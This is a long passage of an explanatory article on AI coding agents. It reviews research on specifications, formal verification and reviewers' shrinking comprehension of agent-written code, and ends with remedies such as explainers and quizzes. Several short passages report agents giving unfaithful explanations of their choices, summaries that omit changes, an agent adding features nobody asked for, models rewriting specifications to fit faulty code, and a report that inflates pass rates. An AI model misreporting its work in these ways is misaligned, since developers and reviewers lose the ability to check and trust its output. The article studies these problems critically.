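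In one project, 13 of the 17 specification files contained only a title and the sentence "Details will be added here", and nobody ever filled them in. Across all 18 projects, 14% of the specifications, including most of those in the project with the placeholders, were added in the same commit as code, so they can't have guided the work in the way the course intended. Students or their agents edited only 12% after coding began. One team added all its specifications on the last day and rewrote the project's history to make them look older, and three of them had dates from before the project existed.

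Only 39% of the added lines of code came from commits that named an existing specification. This average is hard to interpret because two projects with very large amounts of filler linked almost none of their code to specifications. A high figure can also mislead: a third project linked all of its code, but 99.5% of its lines were generated filler that the application never used. Even when a student's commit named a specification, the code may not have met it.

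The deadline and the line count gave students strong reasons to cut corners, so professional teams may well do better. But those teams may also have to produce documents that nobody intends to read, and an agent can now fill in the template in a minute.

### Turning the code back into readable prose

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces the text from the finished code instead. They first studied about 400 bugs in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and judged that a reader could recognise more than 80% of them from an accurate description in ordinary language. Nearly half of those recognisable bugs came from requests that left something out. Recognising the bugs that a description would not reveal mostly required knowledge of Python, such as how a particular library function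 behaves.

The system works in five steps:

1. A model writes a Python program from the request, with assertions that state what must be true before or after certain functions run.
2. A translator turns the program into structured English. It uses a fixed rule for each kind of statement, so a loop or condition always comes out the same way. A model writes short phrases for the parts that don't translate readably, such as calls to libraries.
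3. A model links each requirement in the request to the matching lines of English. It then looks for problems such as missing steps, extra steps, wrong values and choices that the request left open.
4. The person sees the suspicious lines with a question about each. They can accept the proposed change, keep the line or explain what they want. A model then changes the code, and the translator updates the English.
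5. When the person has finished, one tool searches for inputs that break the assertions, and a model checks the library calls. If either finds a fault, the code goes back for repair.

For the refund program, the English text might include "Calculate hours between cancelled_at and event.start_time then return to hours_notice". The system could highlight this line and ask whether the start time should be the current one or the one the customer saw. The developer can answer without knowing Python or trusting an explanation that a model wrote after the change, since such an explanation could easily omit the line.

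Because the English comes from the code, it should match the code except in the phrases a model writes. The reader can then concentrate on whether the English matches what they want. But Yuan and colleagues did not separately test whether the English was accurate. An inaccurate phrase for a library call could hide an error from the reader, and the later check on that call also depends on a model.

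In the main experiment, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the type of task. But a language model that could see the correct solution played the role of the user. Real users would presumably make more mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the system with eight people, half of them professional programmers and half with little programming experience. Each person used each of four methods on two of eight tasks, all of which the model had failed at first. Participants rated this system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it, but it took longer than some of the other methods, especially on short tasks. The evidence is encouraging but weak, since there were only 16 attempts per method and participants rated their own understanding.

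Much of the benefit seems to come from directing people to the right lines. On a harder set of tasks, removing the links between the request and the English cut the success rate with GPT-5.4 from 91.9% to 72.3%. So a person may never read a faulty line that the model fails to highlight. Large programs still take a lot of work even with highlighting, since the system asked an average of 86 questions per finance task with GPT-5.4.

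It also missed requirements that appeared in neither the request nor the code. One task was to record deleted files in a log, but the test required a particular Python logging tool that was not in the request. The English shows the person everything the program does, but they have to notice for themselves what is missing.

### Proofs about the wrong specification

A verifier can prove that a program follows a formal specification for every input the specification covers, which is much stronger assurance than tests give. As with CEGIS, though, a proof can't correct an error in the specification, and models often misstate the requirement when they write specifications.

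Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, separate the requirement *R*, the implementation *I* (the code) and the specification *S*. If Beh(*X*) is the set of behaviours that *X* allows, a specification is faithful when

Beh(*S*) = Beh(*R*)

The verifier checks only whether *I* satisfies *S*, without access to *R*. If the code is wrong and the specification is faithful, the proof should fail.

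Suppose the refund program mistakenly uses a limit of 22 hours instead of 24. A model might specify only that the refund is never negative and never exceeds the ticket price. The proof succeeds, but it would also succeed for a program that never paid refunds. Wang and colleagues call such a specification weak. Or the model might read the code and specify a full refund "with at least 22 hours' notice". The proof succeeds again, because the specification repeats the code's mistake. They call this specification misled. Only a specification with the correct limit would make the proof fail and expose the error.

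The researchers gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and their requirements, without revealing that the programs were wrong, and asked the models to write specifications for the verifier Frama-C.

| Model | Faithful specification | Proof succeeded with a misled specification | Proof succeeded with a weak specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
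| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications had invalid syntax, misstated the requirement in some other way or were too hard to classify. The team sorted them automatically by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact counts are uncertain.

False proofs were a small share of all attempts but about 40% of the successful proofs in this benchmark. The incorrect programs produced 185 proofs, while the models' 1,500 attempts to write specifications for 500 correct programs produced only 277. The share would be lower in a project where most of the code is correct, since the benchmark has nearly two incorrect programs for every correct one. Still, a developer who sees "verified" should ask to see what the verifier proved.

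When the models saw only the code, the number of proofs for correct programs rose from 277 to 341. In one example, the requirement described a growing diamond of cells step by step, while the code calculated the number of cells with a short formula. When GPT-5.5 saw both, it based its specification on the step-by-step description, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. When it saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. The formula was correct, but a wrong one could have passed the same way.

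The share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification rose only from 25% to 29% when the model worked out the requirement before looking at the code, then revised the specification after each proof attempt. If a proof fails because the code is wrong, a model that keeps revising the specification can change it to fit the code.

Yang and colleagues tested specifications without relying on a program. For 164 small tasks, they checked whether each specification allowed examples of correct results and ruled out incorrect ones. The best of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which produced acceptable specifications for 28.05% of the tasks. The worst did so for 1.22%. The scores are low partly because the proofs are difficult. Even when experts had written the specifications, the best model could prove that all the correct examples were allowed for only 30.49%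 of the tasks. So the scores probably understate how good the models' specifications were, but they also show that checking a specification can be nearly as hard as writing one.

### Checking a specification in two languages

When a model writes many specifications for the same task, the most common version can be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, because positions count from 0. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications, and only five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for any list, so a vote would choose that version, and a program that wrongly returned −1 for this list would pass.

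The researchers try to prevent such shared mistakes by making the model express the requirement in two different ways:

1. The model writes ten specifications in an ordinary formal language.
2. An algorithm cuts these into fragments and uses the fragments to build two small languages for this task. Each language can express all ten specifications, but it divides them up differently, so nobody can translate between the two just by swapping names.
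3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver looks for a specification in one language that means exactly the same as one in the other. If it finds a match, the method accepts that specification. If not, the task remains unresolved.

The languages are "contrapuntal", after counterpoint in music, where independent melodies fit together. The model can't copy the structure of a mistaken specification into the other language, so it is less likely to make the same mistake twice.

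Between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct according to tests, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. The accepted specifications were also better at catching faulty programs. On the harder benchmark, those that allowed the correct results rejected 96.2% of the faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative method.

The drawback is that the method accepts far fewer specifications, with at least one accepted for 29.81% of the tasks on the easier benchmark and 8.76% on the harder one. Accepting so few is mostly sensible, because the first attempts seldom included a correct specification, and leaving a task unresolved does less harm than accepting a wrong answer. But in some settings nearly half of the accepted specifications were still wrong. The specifications in both languages come from the same model's first attempts,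 so using two languages doesn't completely remove shared mistakes.

Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a question for the developer to answer. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but didn't specify the answer when the first word is empty. Eight of the ten specifications in one language required "no", while all ten in the other required "yes". Repeated attempts in either language alone would have made the answer look settled. The researchers found this case while examining the results by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method would reveal such gaps.

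If the model always took "before the start" to mean the current start time, it would probably write that reading in both languages, and the solver would find a match. Dai and colleagues designed the method to reduce the need for human review, but the developer of the events site would still have to check the refund for a moved event.

### Tests for a useful text

A developer can test a plan, specification or other text before relying on it:

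1. Give a colleague the text and a few edge cases, and ask what the program should do. For the refund rule, the cases should include an event that moves earlier and one that moves later. If the colleague has to open the code or guess, the text leaves out something important.
2. Change 24 hours to 22 in a copy of the code and run all the checks. At least one should fail. If the agent writes both the specification and the checks, the developer should supply a few of the cases and the expected refunds.
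3. Rename a class or reorganise some files without changing what the program does. The statements about behaviour should still be true. Details that have become false belong in a temporary plan for that change.
4. Look for the choices the agent made and the questions nobody has answered. Claudino and colleagues recommend marking unresolved points explicitly. A specification with no open questions may be complete, or the agent may have filled the gaps without mentioning it.
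5. Ask the person who approved the text what they would have decided differently, or which choice they were least sure about. If they can't say, they may not have read it closely, and a shorter text with the important decisions at the top would probably serve them better.

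## How understanding falls behind the agent

Suppose the developer of the events site approves a good specification, lets an agent build from it for a month, and then finds they can't explain how refunds work. The agent may have made too many changes to read. The developer may have read the changes but learned less than they would have by writing the code. Or they may know what the code does but not why, because they never opened the agent's log or because the reasons the agent gave were not the real ones.

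Understanding falls behind the agent because of volume, authorship and hidden reasoning. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. More reading time helps with volume, for example, but it won't reveal why the agent used the current start time if the reason isn't in the code.

### More changes than people can read

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* Most of them also use agents in their own work. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000. The interviewee added that nobody can really read that much and that people have started to give up.

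Suppose someone spends ten hours a week reading changes. With 300 lines to read, they have two minutes for each. With 10,000 lines they have 3.6 seconds, and with 20,000 they have 1.8. Reading for 40 hours and doing no other work would raise this to between 7 and 14 seconds a line, which may be long enough to read the line but not to work out what else depends on it. Five people with ten hours each could split the 20,000 lines and have nine seconds per line, but each would read only a fifth of the changes.

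Company records are more reliable than that one person's estimate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

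The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the average size grew in the same proportion, the number of changed lines per reviewer rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level (3.1 ÷ 1.5 × 61 ÷ 35).

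The company coped mainly by automating more of its code review. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The table below applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
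|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

### What flat revert rates show

Quality did not obviously drop. Developers merged 85% of pull requests by the end, compared with 91% at the start, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. If the thinner review had let through many changes that broke the software straight away, somebody would probably have reverted them, so these figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

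Revert rates are much weaker evidence about problems that take longer to appear. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and they may decide to patch it instead. If the refund program paid £20 to customers who should get £40, the error could continue for months without a revert. A stable revert rate can also hide a growing number of faults. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the rate didn't rise.

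Revert rates also can't show whether anyone understood the code that stayed. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed described giving bugs back to an AI when people could not understand the code, then running the tests. A team that works this way could keep its revert rate flat while understanding less and less of its software.

Other studies of how closely people review AI-written changes seem to conflict, partly because they count different things. At the company above, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those written by people, though developers merged the agents' pull requests faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests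 by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

These results can all be true, because a typical pull request can get more comments while a typical line gets fewer. None of the counts directly measures understanding. A reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, or object to a variable's name without understanding what the change does.

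### Code that someone else wrote

People can also lose understanding of a program short enough to read in a minute. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chat. They then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. In a refund program, such an error might be "at least 25 hours" instead of "at least 24". The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about comprehension, so they had no special reason to study the code.

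On average, participants completed the search for errors 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated, and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task had significantly worse comprehension. However, only 36% of participants said they understood their self-written code better, and each program was only a single function.

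Oertel and colleagues cite two experiments that did not find a gap. One, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In the other, developers who took over code written with AI's help did not find it harder to maintain. The maintenance result is compatible with an authorship effect, because the original developer loses the head start they would have had from writing the code themselves, while a newcomer has to learn it from scratch whether a person or an AI wrote it.

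Agents don't seem to write in an especially difficult style. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) analysed 5,027 Python files from agents' pull requests and classified over 90% of the language features as basic, much as in human pull requests. A program made of simple lines can still be hard to follow if it is long or badly organised.

### A game built with an agent or a chatbot

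Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested comprehension in more detail with 54 computer science students. The students had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

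- The agent edited the student's files directly. It showed its changes for approval and summarised what it had done.
- The chatbot could not see the student's code. It gave brief help and generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it in the questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers checked samples of them. Nobody had told the students to expect questions.

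| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 |
| What is this code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

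*d* = (*M*chatbot − *M*agent) / *s*

Over all the questions, the effect size *d* was above 0.80, which researchers conventionally call large. If the assistants made no difference, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be below 0.002.

The biggest gap was in recognising one's own code, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This partly tests memory, and a developer who forgets a line can look it up. The gap in explaining what code is for is more worrying, because a developer needs to know its purpose to judge whether a change makes sense.

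The two groups did almost equally well at predicting what would happen if the code changed, which is also part of comprehension. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who use agents still learn how the website behaves. Both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they can't have been very easy. But each student answered at most three, so the test may have been too coarse to detect a modest difference.

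The amount of code may also explain some of the gap in understanding. The agent group's JavaScript files, which contained most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, probably because their games met more of the requirements. Within the agent group, students with shorter files tended to understand them better. So the experiment shows that working with this agent reduced comprehension, but not how much of the loss came from not writing the code and how much from having more of it.

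### Changing the game without the agent

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using the chatbot. The agent group met about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

The agent group had an advantage and a disadvantage here. They started from games that worked better, but they understood them less. The researchers estimated the two effects with a statistical model, on a scale where 1 means meeting every requirement:

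| Source of the difference | Effect of having used the agent |
|---|---|
| More accurate starting code | +0.177 |
| Lower comprehension | −0.204 |
| Everything else | +0.065 |
| Total | +0.038 |

Subtracting the advantage of better starting code from the agent group's small lead gives 0.065 − 0.204 = −0.139. By this estimate, the agent group would have done about 14 points worse than the chatbot group if both had started from equally accurate games.

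This calculation is less reliable than the comparison of comprehension scores because the researchers assigned the assistants at random but could not do the same with comprehension or initial accuracy. A persistent student, for example, might both understand more and do better on the second task, which would make comprehension look more useful than it is.

The better starting code also matters, since in practice people who use agents get to keep it. A team that needs one small change may be better off with working code it only partly understands. But if the team keeps losing understanding, the disadvantage could grow with each change, which this experiment couldn't test because it had only one round.

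### Prompting and reviewing habits

The researchers also looked at how students in the agent group wrote prompts and reviewed edits. For each method, the table shows the average comprehension score of the students who used it at least once, and their average on a web programming quiz they took before the experiment.

| Method | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompting* | | | |
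| Asked the agent to explain the project | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Copied the task's requirements | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Reported problems for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Turned requirements into technical instructions | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| *Reviewing* | | | |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected or rewrote edits | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
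| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Students who gave technical instructions scored about nine points higher than those who copied the requirements, though their background scores were similar. Someone who writes "put the status message in a paragraph under the heading" has already decided how part of the page will work. Surprisingly, those who asked for explanations scored lowest, although the paper's text says that those who copied did. With only six students, the order could easily be due to chance.

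Students who accepted edits file by file scored 16 points higher than those who accepted them automatically. But they also scored 11 points higher on the background quiz, so they probably would have understood more anyway. Balepur and colleagues found the same general pattern after allowing for background, but they call the analysis exploratory. Some groups had only five to seven students, and the same student could be counted more than once. Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot group, which averaged about 84% across the four types of question.

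Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, but in the agent group their games were no more accurate than those of students who knew less. A teacher or employer looking at a game made with the agent would therefore have little idea how much the student knew.

The students seemed to notice the problem, since their ratings of their own understanding tended to match their scores, but they still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its edits despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

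GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is far behind current models. A better agent might write code that is easier to understand. It might also make so few visible mistakes that people stop looking at the code, so it isn't clear whether the gap would be smaller or larger today.

### Learning a skill and understanding a program

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They completed two coding tasks with or without AI and then took a quiz.

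The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect on quiz scores as *d* = 0.738 and reports that participants who delegated to the AI scored lowest. The group without AI also ran into more errors specific to Trio, and The Decoder reports that these errors apparently helped them understand it. An agent that fixes such errors before anyone sees them may therefore remove some of the most useful practice.

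Balepur and colleagues distinguish learning, which is gaining skills that people can use elsewhere, from understanding, which is being able to reason about and work with their own code. A developer may know a great deal about time zones without knowing which start time the refund program uses, or may know the start time but be unable to write a similar program for a different site.

A developer can repair a gap in understanding by studying the program, but a gap in skill will remain on the next project. The two also affect each other. Someone who never learned Trio will struggle to explain a program that uses it, and Anthropic says the trial set out to test, among other things, whether participants understood the code they had just written.

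A lack of skill could in turn make people delegate more. Oertel and colleagues describe a survey of 299 science and engineering students in which routine, trusting use of AI was associated with less reflection and critical thinking. The researchers who ran the survey propose a cycle in which delegation weakens people's ability to work alone, which then increases their reliance on AI. A survey can't establish that this cycle exists, because students who already reflect less may use AI more.

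These experiments are also too short to show what happens to an experienced developer's understanding of a system over a year or more. Balepur and colleagues tested students, Shen and Tamkin mostly junior engineers, and Oertel and colleagues a mixed group that included professionals. All of them worked on something new and took the test soon afterwards. The company data from He and colleagues covers 28 months and developers at every level of seniority, but it measures output and review, not comprehension.

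### Reasons the developer doesn't see

A developer can understand every line of the refund code and still not know why the agent wrote it that way. If the program uses the current start time, the agent may have compared it with the alternatives and preferred it, or it may have used it because the database didn't keep the old one. The code would be identical, but in the second case the developer still has to decide which start time to use, a question neither they nor the agent has considered.

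Agents often leave a record of their reasoning, but people may not read it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there is no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, read the first one's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. Both researchers work at one of the companies most reliant on AI, so their remarks don't show how common this is elsewhere.

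Companies might also not require anyone to understand the work. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person could do all three without understanding what Claude produced.

Reading the agent's explanation helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the choice. Suppose the agent writes that it used the current start time "to keep the rule simple", but it would have used the original time if the database had stored it. The explanation is not faithful, even though it sounds reasonable and nothing in the code contradicts it.

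The developer could test the agent's explanation by adding the original start time to a copy of the database and giving the agent the same request again. If the agent now uses the original time, simplicity was probably not the main reason. The developer would need to repeat the test several times because an agent's choices can vary between runs. Few people will do this for every explanation, so it is safer to treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis about its behaviour.

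Summaries can also leave things out, and a developer who reads only the summary will miss them. In the game experiment, the agent added features to one student's program that the task didn't ask for. Balepur and colleagues leave it to future work to ensure that an agent's summary faithfully explains every change.

Even a report that contains only facts can be misleading. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a woman with no formal software training who built a healthcare platform with agents and relied on automated checks and other agents to review the code. One report calculated its pass rate using only the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks silently failed to run and 76 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 95% rather than 76%. An audit also stopped running without producing an error, and some backup monitors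 checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

This is a single case, and it concerns false reassurance about results rather than an agent's account of its own reasons. But it shows why a second agent doesn't remove the need for understanding. The operator still had to know what each check had examined and what a pass meant.

### How the gap becomes cognitive debt

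A team that keeps accepting changes it doesn't fully understand builds up cognitive debt. Storey contrasts this with technical debt, the design shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Cognitive debt is in people's minds, so a team can have clean, well-organised code and still be unable to change it safely.

Storey describes a student team that was in trouble by the seventh or eighth week of the course, and whose simple changes kept breaking other things. The students blamed messy code, and they may have been partly right. Storey doesn't mention how much of the code AI had written. This anecdote about one team suggests that a small team can lose track of its own software within two months, but it doesn't suggest that agents cause this.

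The difficulty may seem to arrive suddenly because changes can affect each other. Ten changes that nobody can explain form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. The changes in most pairs won't affect each other, but the team no longer knows in which pairs they do.

Some developers object that cognitive debt is just a new name for poor engineering, since clear specifications, careful reviews, tests and documentation should keep a team's knowledge up to date. Storey agrees in principle but argues that AI changes the incentives, because code becomes easy to produce but still takes time to understand. The company that He and colleagues studied fits her argument. It already had a review process, but as output grew, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on fewer of those they reviewed.

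Teams can take on this debt knowingly. Lyu and colleagues describe people who accept code they can't yet explain because it works and they have deadlines. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, but saw no choice except to keep going. Teams can also take on the debt without noticing, according to a review of practitioners' writing cited by Oertel and colleagues, especially when developers accept solutions without trying to understand them.

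Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. Some use it to mean a decline in a person's mental effort or skill, while Storey uses it to mean a team's loss of shared understanding. For Oertel and colleagues, a person has cognitive debt if they don't understand the system well enough for a particular task they need to do.

On that definition, the amount of debt depends on what the developer wants to do next. The developer of the events site can correct a spelling mistake on the refund page without knowing how the program calculates refunds. To let someone cancel two tickets out of a group of five, they would need to know which start time the program uses, how it rounds half a penny and whether it refunds the booking fee. They may not discover how little they understand until a customer asks to cancel only some of their tickets.

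## Methods that restore understanding

The developer could study the refund program now, before anyone asks to cancel two tickets out of five, or have an agent handle that request when it comes. Developers disagree about which is wiser, and the disagreement matters because every method of restoring understanding uses up some of the time that agents save.

### Whether developers need to understand the code

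In the July talk *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, argues that people need to understand an agent's code so that they can participate in the project. People usually say they need to understand it to verify it, but Litt thinks this is the wrong reason. He expects agents to do more and more of the checking and is happy to let them. A project takes many rounds with an agent, and what a person learns in one round gives them ideas for the next. For example, a developer who knows that the refund program stores the start time each customer saw might think of printing "full refund until 18:00 on Friday" on the ticket.

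Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, replied that not knowing the details can be a sensible risk. People often borrow on purpose, even though the word "debt" makes it sound like a mistake, and finance calls this leverage because it magnifies both gains and losses. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to ship code it doesn't understand. Haldar added that programmers have always relied on forgetting. Nobody who writes an app also keeps the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind. A good abstraction lets programmers safely ignore what lies beneath it, so they should aim to understand the right layer for the decision at hand.

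Haldar and Litt make different assumptions about how well agents check their own work. Haldar's argument depends on the hidden layer being reliable. He concedes that in most cases agents are not yet like compilers, though he thinks that for some kinds of app people can already keep the specification and treat the code as disposable. He also doubts that people can fill the gap by supervising, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation, which describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, while operators must still handle the rare emergencies. Litt assumes that agents will become good at checking, and his argument would hold even if they became perfect at it.

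I think Haldar is right that nobody can understand everything, but the comparison with compilers is imperfect because an agent may decide which start time a refund depends on, and a compiler never does. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks the need to understand code depends on what the code does. He sees little need to know the details of code that only fetches data and passes it on in a standard format, but he worries when the core of an application becomes a black box. He has also lost track of how projects worked after adding whole features without reviewing the code.

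Tests don't remove the need for understanding either. Osmani points out in *Comprehension Debt* (2026) that nobody writes a test for behaviour they haven't imagined, such as an item turning completely transparent while a user drags it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) separates measures that build comprehension from safeguards that only limit the damage when it is missing. For instance, an extra reviewer may catch a faulty refund without the developer learning anything about refunds.

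### Explanations that start with the background

Developers normally review a change as a diff, which lists the altered lines file by file. Litt has his agent write an explainer to read first. He shares the prompt on GitHub as geoffreylitt's *explain-diff*, and it asks for four parts:

1. The background describes how the existing system works, with a longer introduction that experienced readers can skip.
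2. The intuition conveys the main idea of the change, using diagrams and small made-up examples.
3. The code walkthrough presents the changes in an order that makes sense to a reader, with prose in between. Litt calls this a "literate diff", a name that echoes literate programming.
4. The quiz has five questions about the change.

For the new refund rule, the explainer would first describe how the site used to overwrite an event's start time whenever the organiser moved it. It would then show the customer who cancelled 30 hours ahead and got £20, followed by the new database column and the code that reads it. In an ordinary diff, the developer might see the column before knowing why the site needs it.

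Litt uses the prompt every day and finds a literate diff faster to review than a raw one, but he still reads the raw diff afterwards. This is one person's experience. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) provides a little evidence for putting the background first. It found that beginners were much more likely to misunderstand a model's code if they had also misunderstood the problem it was meant to solve.

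*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes Ivie, a tool that attaches brief AI explanations to code a model has just generated. Programmers answered comprehension questions faster with Ivie than with an ordinary chatbot in the code editor, and got 90.2% right compared with 65.0%. Putting an explanation next to the line it explains seems to help, but the result doesn't show whether a long explainer about a change to many files works as well.

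Some developers ask for two versions of a plan. Willison passes on a tip from Nathan Baschez, who has the model write a technical version for itself and an entertaining essay for him. This takes little effort, but the two versions can differ. For example, a developer could approve an essay in which customers keep the start time they saw, then get software that looks up the current start time because the technical version called for it.

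### The false sense of understanding

A clear explanation can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. According to *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, the AI Engineer conference's account of the talk, Litt once sent a colleague code he believed he had read and understood, but he couldn't answer a basic question she asked about it.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found the same overconfidence in experiments. It tested how well people understood model-written statements of what must be true after a program runs, and found that they judged these statements poorly and with too much confidence. Developers who rely on such statements to learn what a program guarantees may therefore be wrong without feeling unsure.

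An explanation can also make people trust an answer more than they should. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations failed to stop people accepting wrong AI advice and sometimes made the problem worse. People apparently took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

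The explanation may be wrong too. The review that describes Ivie also reports that CodeAid, a teaching tool, explained code accurately 95% of the time. If an explainer contained 20 such explanations and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Current models are probably more accurate, but the reader can't easily tell which passage is wrong because it will be as fluent as the others.

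### Quizzes before sharing work

After failing to answer his colleague, Litt made a rule not to send an agent's code to anyone until he can pass the quiz at the end of the explainer. He does the same when he reviews other people's code. He thinks of the quiz as a "speed regulator" and says it has revealed gaps in his understanding surprisingly often. It takes a few minutes and forces him to try to answer questions, which reading doesn't.

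The quizzes can be poor. People who tried Litt's prompt complained on GitHub that the correct answer was always the longest, or usually the second option, so they could pass without reading the questions. One of them rewrote the prompt to shuffle the options, keep them about the same length and base each wrong answer on a real misunderstanding. That should make guessing harder, but neither Litt nor his users have measured whether people who pass understand the code better.

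*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects practitioners' proposals for regular audits of how well team members understand a feature's purpose, its design decisions and how they might change it. One practitioner suggests measuring the share of a system's rules for which nobody knows the reason. The paper warns against using the scores to judge individuals, which seems wise because people who fear a bad score may ask an agent for the answers.

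### A trial of compulsory explanations

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a check of this kind helps people repair agent-written code. Its 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses, and none had worked professionally with React, the web framework they had to use. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with an "Explanation Gate".

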